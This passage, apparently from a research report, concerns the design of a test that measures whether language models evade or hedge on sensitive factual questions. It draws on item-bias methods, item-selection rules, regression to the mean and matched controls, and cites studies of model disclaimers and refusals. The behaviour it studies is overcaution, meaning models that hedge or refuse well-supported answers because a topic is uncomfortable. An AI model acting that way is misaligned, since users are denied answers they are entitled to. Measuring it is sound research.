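3. Statisticians compare male with female students, and White with minority students, among those who did about equally well on the rest of the test.
4. ACT rejects items with larger differences. Items with smaller ones go to a panel of subject experts, varied in gender and ethnicity, who look for a cause.
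5. If the panel finds none, the item can enter a future test.

For the first step, Hambleton and Rodgers (1995) give reviewers a list of sample questions in *Item Bias Review*. Some are about familiarity, such as whether one group is more likely to know the vocabulary. Others are about how an item portrays people, such as whether it shows boys as creative and girls as needing help. Hambleton and Rodgers also tell reviewers to avoid material that is offensive, demeaning or emotionally charged.

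The third step is to look for *differential item functioning*, meaning that people of equal ability from different groups answer an item correctly at different rates. A gap in raw success rates is not enough, because one group may have learned more of the subject. ACT therefore sorts students into ten bands by total score, compares the groups within each band and pools the results. Suppose that in a middle band, 60% of the boys and 50% of the girls answer an item correctly. The boys' odds of success are 1.5 (60 to 40) and the girls' are 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5. Statisticians multiply its natural logarithm by −2.35 to put it on a standard scale of difficulty, where zero means no difference. If the ratio is the same in every band, the result is −0.95, which is negligible by convention because its absolute value is below 1.

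According to Lin and Steedle, practically none of the expert panel's reviews identify a reason why an item flagged by statistical methods might be biased, and some of the flagged mathematics items contain only numbers and symbols. Chance explains part of this. ACT's method flagged about 6% of more than 10,000 items in each comparison, and a test at the 5% level would produce many false alarms even if every item were fair.

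Offence and unequal difficulty are different faults, which is another reason not to expect much agreement. Hambleton and Rodgers describe an item that asked pupils for an object beginning with the same sound as "hand". The answer was "heart", but Black pupils more often chose the car, because a car was a "hog" in the slang they knew. The item was unfair without offending anyone. Another of their examples, a question about the high suicide rate among Native Americans, might distress a Native American student who answers it correctly. They add that upsetting material may still put candidates off and lower their performance, so the faults can overlap. Some researchers contend that reviewers cannot detect bias at all and can only judge whether an item seems fair.

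A team building an evasion test therefore shouldn't judge its raters by whether they can predict who gets an item right. It can apply the same statistical idea to the ratings and check whether liberals and conservatives who find the whole set equally uncomfortable still rate one item differently. The item-by-group term in the previous section measures this. An exam board would treat a large difference as a warning, but a team building an evasion test can use it to learn whose discomfort the item involves. Applying the method to the models as test-takers would be harder, because ACT wants at least 200 students in each group and no developer has 200 distinct models to compare with another developer's.

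Hambleton and Rodgers would have reviewers remove material that is controversial for a particular group. That would probably rule out the question about the children of first cousins, which an evasion test has to keep. Most of their other checks still apply, such as those for ambiguous wording, unfamiliar terms and clues to the answer, because a model may reasonably hedge on a badly written question. Insulting terms should also be removed. If an item is uncomfortable only because of a rude word, the team should replace the word and have people rate the new version.

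### Four ways to choose from the same scores

Items A, B and C from the previous section all average 3.0 on a balanced panel, although A upsets group L, C upsets the other group, and B moderately bothers both groups. Different selection rules would keep different items. The cut-offs here are arbitrary.

| Selection rule | Balanced panel keeps | Panel that is 70% group L keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 3 | A, B, C | A, B |
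| Lowest-group score of at least 2.5 | B | B |
| Equal numbers that offend each side, with a group gap of at least 1 point | A, C | A, C |
| Keep everything and analyse the scores | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The simplest rule is to select questions whose mean score passes a cut-off, which is how Sun and colleagues picked out the most controversial Quora questions. This rule favours the group with the most raters, which is why it drops C when the panel is lopsided.

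The lowest-group rule admits a question only if every group's average sensitivity score is above a threshold. Apart from chance, a group's average doesn't depend on how many of its members join the panel, so the groups' relative sizes don't affect which questions enter. The rule makes a test look fair to both sides, but it excludes every taboo that only one side holds, and such taboos make up much of politics. Each group a team adds makes the rule stricter, because one more average has to be above the threshold.

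It is unclear whether enough questions would qualify. An evasion test needs answers that both sides dislike and that the evidence supports, and nobody has counted how many there are. In the Cato Institute's survey, majorities of both parties objected to 10 of the 12 remarks, but several of those 10 were insults.

Equal quotas put each group's taboos in the test, but they don't balance it on their own. If members of group L rate the items that offend them 4.5 on average, and members of group C rate theirs only 3.2, a model that is equally cautious about offending either group will look more cautious about offending L. The team should match the two sets in how strongly they offend as well as in size.

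Quotas can also lead a team to accept weaker evidence. Suppose it finds 40 well-supported answers that upset one side and 15 that upset the other. It can drop 25 of the 40 or look for 25 more to add to the 15, but by the twentieth it may be accepting weaker studies than it would have at the start. A test with 15 answers on each side is smaller but sounder than one that includes doubtful answers. Setting the minimum evidence rating before anyone sees the sensitivity scores would help keep those answers out.

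The last rule keeps all the items and treats sensitivity as a variable in the analysis. Suppose a model evades item A in 60% of attempts, item B in 40% and item C in 20%. The three items have the same mean rating, so the mean can't explain these differences. Judging by the group averages, the model seems to evade items more often when they upset group L. But the two groups' averages add up to 6 on each of these three items, so the model could instead be evading items less often when they upset group C.

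A harmless item settles it. If both groups rate item D at 1.0 and the model evades it 10% of the time, this equation fits all four items:

evasion (%) = −5 + 14.2 × (L's average) + 0.8 × (C's average)

Evasion rises by about 14 percentage points with each extra point of discomfort in group L, and by less than one with each extra point in group C. A real analysis would need far more than four items, a method such as logistic regression, which cannot predict percentages below zero, and difficulty and subject as additional variables. But the example shows why a team benefits from keeping questions that cause no discomfort.

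Once people have rated the questions, keeping all of them adds little cost because models are cheap to run. But the results then depend on what was in the pool. If nine in ten candidates are mild, the analysis will provide plenty of evidence about mild questions and little about the sensitive ones that matter, so it is sensible to include similar numbers at each level of sensitivity.

An earlier selection may also have shaped the pool. Sun and colleagues drew most of their sample from Quora questions that GPT-3.5 had scored 4 or 5 for controversy. Human annotators then rated 12% of the sampled questions with a score of 5 as highly controversial, compared with 8% of those with a score of 4 and about 1% to 3% of those with lower scores. GPT-3.5's scores therefore seem to have helped identify controversial questions, though not very precisely.

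However, GPT-3.5 had given most of the Quora questions low scores. Scaling the sample up to the full set suggests about 12,400 highly controversial questions, nearly half of which GPT-3.5 would have scored 3 or lower. The estimate for the low scores is rough because it rests on just 84 questions. Still, those 84 make up less than 4% of the 2,281 questions in the final set, which therefore mostly covers controversies that GPT-3.5 detected. A team can correct for uneven sampling by weighting each question by the inverse of its chance of selection. A question with a one-in-three chance would then count three times, and one with a 1% chance would count 100 times, so the result would depend heavily on a few questions. Sampling more low-scoring questions from the start is better.

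### Public opinion in two recent evaluations

Two studies from 2026 use public opinion to evaluate political answers, but neither uses it to choose questions by how uncomfortable they are. In the first, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 Americans. Each participant gave a position on four of 20 political issues and then rated one AI-written answer for each of the four.

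The researchers defined neutrality so that they could test it. They considered only answers for which raising one side's approval would mean lowering the other's, and called neutral the one that both sides approve of most equally. An answer with a short paragraph for each side met this definition on 60% of the issues. They also note that a team could instead maximise the approval of the less satisfied side, which is similar to the lowest-group rule.

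The researchers chose the issues themselves, guided by an earlier study and by surveys of the problems Americans consider most important, and the panel judged the answers. The researchers preferred questions of value, such as whether to favour carbon taxes, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Their balanced answer, with a paragraph for each side, suits questions of value. It would be an evasive reply to a factual question like the one about cousins' children, no matter how many people approved of it.

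Some of their methods would transfer well. They measured how much people's approval of an answer falls when it presents both sides instead of agreeing with them, and suggest using this drop to indicate how controversial an issue is. The drop averaged less than 10%, but it was 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. This method uses people's reactions to something they have just read rather than what they say about a topic in general. However, it captures dislike of hearing the other side, which may differ from discomfort with a fact.

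Stray and colleagues also divided participants by their position on each issue instead of by party. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal-conservative divide. Quotas based only on party would not account for the sides people take on such items. A team could ask raters for their position on each item's subject, but this would lengthen an already long form. For future work, the researchers suggest using public opinion data or legislative votes to find controversial issues instead of picking them by hand, and extending the approach to disputes about facts.

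The second study comes closer to a sensitivity score for topics. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) examined whether search engines and chatbots favoured one party's concerns before the 2024 American election. They scored each of 15 topics as the share of Republican voters who considered it important minus the share of Democratic voters who did. A topic important to 70% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats would score +20 points.

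This is a difference in how important groups find a topic, rather than how offensive they find it. Both parties' voters may care a great deal about inflation without finding it awkward to discuss.

The shares came from two surveys. The Pew Research Center let people choose several important issues, while YouGov let them choose only one. Damião and colleagues averaged the two gaps where both surveys covered a topic. Shares and the gaps between them are usually smaller when people can pick only one issue, so the Pew survey probably had more influence on the scores.

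The researchers wrote the queries themselves and used the scores to classify topics in the results, not to select queries. In Google's results, 83% of the topics were more important to Republicans, or 62% when the economy was excluded. A team that chooses questions by the gap between groups' scores should likewise drop one subject at a time to see whether its conclusion depends on any single subject. The study also excluded queries that the chatbots refused to answer. This is reasonable when counting the topics chatbots mention, but in a test of evasion, the refusals would be part of the result.

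### Why the highest scores are too high

Any cut-off lets some items through by chance. An item can score high because people find it uncomfortable or because a few harsh raters happened to rate it, and both tend to be true of the highest-scoring items. If new people rate those items, their scores will fall on average, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

Reliability determines how far they should fall. With five raters per item, the example in the previous section had a reliability of 0.63. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, an item's expected true distance from the average is its observed distance multiplied by the reliability. An item with an observed score 1.6 standard deviations above average is therefore expected to have a true score only about 1.0 above it (0.63 × 1.6), in the same units.

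In that example, one standard deviation of the five-rater averages is about 0.9 points. If the average item scores 2.5, an item 1.6 standard deviations above that scores about 3.9, but its expected true score is 3.4. The item would pass a cut-off of 3.5 even though its true score is probably lower than that. With 30 raters and a reliability of 0.91, an item scoring 3.9 would have an expected true score of about 3.8.

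Some of the 2,281 questions in the Quora set were probably included by chance, because at most five annotators rated each question and they often disagreed. These questions can't be identified from the original ratings.

Selecting on the group gap makes this worse, because the gap combines the errors in two averages. In the previous section's example with ten raters per group, the multilevel model kept two-thirds of each group's departure from what the model would otherwise predict. If group L's departure is +0.9 and group C's is −0.9, the apparent gap of 1.8 points shrinks to 1.2. A team filling quotas from a small panel could select many "partisan" items that both sides find about equally uncomfortable.

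Noise in the scores also affects a team that keeps every item, because it makes the model look less responsive to people's discomfort than it is. Suppose evasion truly rises by 10 percentage points for each point of sensitivity. If the scores have a reliability of 0.63, a simple regression will show a rise of only about 6.3 percentage points. Adding more items wouldn't correct this. It would take better ratings or a statistical adjustment for their unreliability.

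The cleanest way to correct inflated scores for selected items is to have a second set of people rate them and report only the second scores. For 100 items and two groups of 91 raters, this requires another 18,200 ratings. Dropping items with low second scores would make the remaining scores slightly too high again, so the team should decide in advance to keep the whole set. Alternatively, the team could avoid collecting new ratings by publishing scores that the multilevel model has already pulled toward the average.

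The same thing happens when researchers select questions by a model's behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues kept the questions that Qwen answered least accurately in only five attempts each. Some of those attempts were probably unlucky, so Qwen would likely do a little better on the same questions a second time.

### Matched control items

Suppose a model hedges on 45% of the sensitive items in a test. It may be avoiding uncomfortable answers, or it may hedge on nearly half of all questions. *Matched control items*, which are questions of similar difficulty and evidential support that raters find unobjectionable, help distinguish these explanations. If the model hedges on 15% of the controls, the difference is 30 points. With 100 items of each kind, and assuming the items are independent, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

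For the question about the children of first cousins, a control might ask whether twins are more likely than single babies to be born early. Both questions are about a comparative risk to children, both have good evidence behind them, and someone might ask a doctor either one. Few people would mind the question about twins, though again no panel has rated it. A question about the boiling point of water would be a worse control because models may add warnings to anything medical, and that could explain a difference between their answers about cousins and their answers about water.

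Difficulty needs particular care because models can hedge more often on questions they get wrong. In the experiments in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If those rates applied to a test in which a model answered 90% of the controls correctly but only 60% of the sensitive items, it would hedge on about 12.5% of the controls and 16.5% of the sensitive items. Difficulty alone would account for that four-point difference, which is a small part of a 30-point difference but most of a five-point one.

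Vague questions have a similar effect. When a prompt left out information needed to identify its subject, the models hedged on 16.4% of their correct answers, compared with 8.2% when the prompt was complete. Sensitive questions are easy to write vaguely, as with the claim in the professors' survey that social influence "sometimes" produces a transgender identity, so the control questions should match the sensitive ones in precision.

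If the team measures difficulty by the tested model's accuracy on free-form answers, sensitive questions will look harder than they are, because evasive answers don't count as correct. The team will then match them with hard control questions. The model will hedge more on those controls, which hides part of the effect. The team can avoid this by using experts' estimates of difficulty or the success rate of people with relevant knowledge.

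The controls should also use the same format as the sensitive items. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) compared how often models gave neutral responses in several roles. The models were generally most neutral when writing their own answers, particularly on controversial and subjective questions and on questions with no known answer. They took sides more readily when choosing between two answers or debating. If the sensitive items asked for an essay and the controls asked for a choice, the comparison would partly measure the effect of format.

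The highest score from any rater group matters most when choosing controls, because a control should be unobjectionable to everyone. Because of regression to the mean, the controls' true sensitivity will tend to be higher than measured, while that of the sensitive items will tend to be lower. If the sensitive items score 1.6 standard deviations above average and the controls score 1.6 below, the measured difference is 3.2 standard deviations, but at a reliability of 0.63 the expected true difference is only 2.0.

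A control question can sometimes differ from the question it is paired with by a single word. *Do LLMs exhibit demographic parity in responses to queries about Human Rights?* (2025) asked models about the rights of different identity groups. Models hedged more about some groups' rights than others', and largely agreed on which groups those were. The disparities persisted when the researchers reworded the questions. Because the right can stay the same while the group changes, difficulty and subject are less likely to explain the result. Factual questions are harder to pair this way, since changing the group often changes the answer or the strength of the evidence.

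The same project's grading instructions, printed in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), would also be useful in an evasion test. They have a language model check whether a response offers several perspectives and, if so, how it treats them. A response counts as hedging if it gives an opposing view equal weight, mentions one but plays it down, or hints at one without explaining it. It does not count if it brings up an opposing view and firmly rejects it. The response "some people deny this, but they are wrong" answers the question, but a grader looking only for mentions of disagreement would mark it down.

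### Do models hedge more on questions that people mind?

A limited search found no study that relates people's sensitivity ratings of individual questions to how often models hedge on them. Such a study would need human ratings, an evidence rating for each answer and a range of questions, including harmless ones. The closest work has one or two of these.

Sun and colleagues gave several models 2,281 questions that human raters had found highly controversial, and counted how many answers began with "As an AI language model" or similar words. GPT-3.5 began 84.3% of its answers this way, GPT-4 46.8%, and two versions of the open model Falcon 42.2% and 25.9%. Dolly, another open model, never did. These results can't show that controversy caused the disclaimers, because the researchers tested only controversial questions. GPT-3.5 might have begun many of its answers to uncontroversial questions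 with the same phrase.

Other studies compare topics without a panel's ratings of each question. *MillStone* (2025) asked models for their positions on contested issues. One model refused to take a position in more than 30% of its responses on 19 of the issues (17.8%), and refusals were especially common on controversial political subjects. This pattern is consistent with models avoiding what people find uncomfortable, but declining to take a side may be entirely proper, since most of the issues are matters of opinion, such as whether the American penny should stay in circulation.

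The findings on neutrality in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* are hard to interpret because the models were also neutral on questions to which nobody knows the answer, where neutrality is correct.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) compared controversial topics such as euthanasia with uncontroversial ones such as national parks. Models gave more consistent answers on the uncontroversial topics across several countries and languages. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on those topics, while the difference for GPT-4o was about 17%. These models are now old, and inconsistency is not the same as evasion, since a model can evade a question in the same words every time or contradict itself while sounding sure.

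A first direct test could use existing ratings. The Quora annotators also rated nearly 27,000 questions that fell short of the "highly controversial" threshold, and many of these could serve as controls. Researchers could select the factual questions from across the full range of ratings, have experts rate the evidence, and see whether current models hedge more as the Quora ratings rise. Because those ratings are several years old and come from a narrow group, a weak relationship could mean either that models don't respond to people's discomfort or that the ratings don't measure it well. A strong relationship would still be worth following up with a more varied panel.
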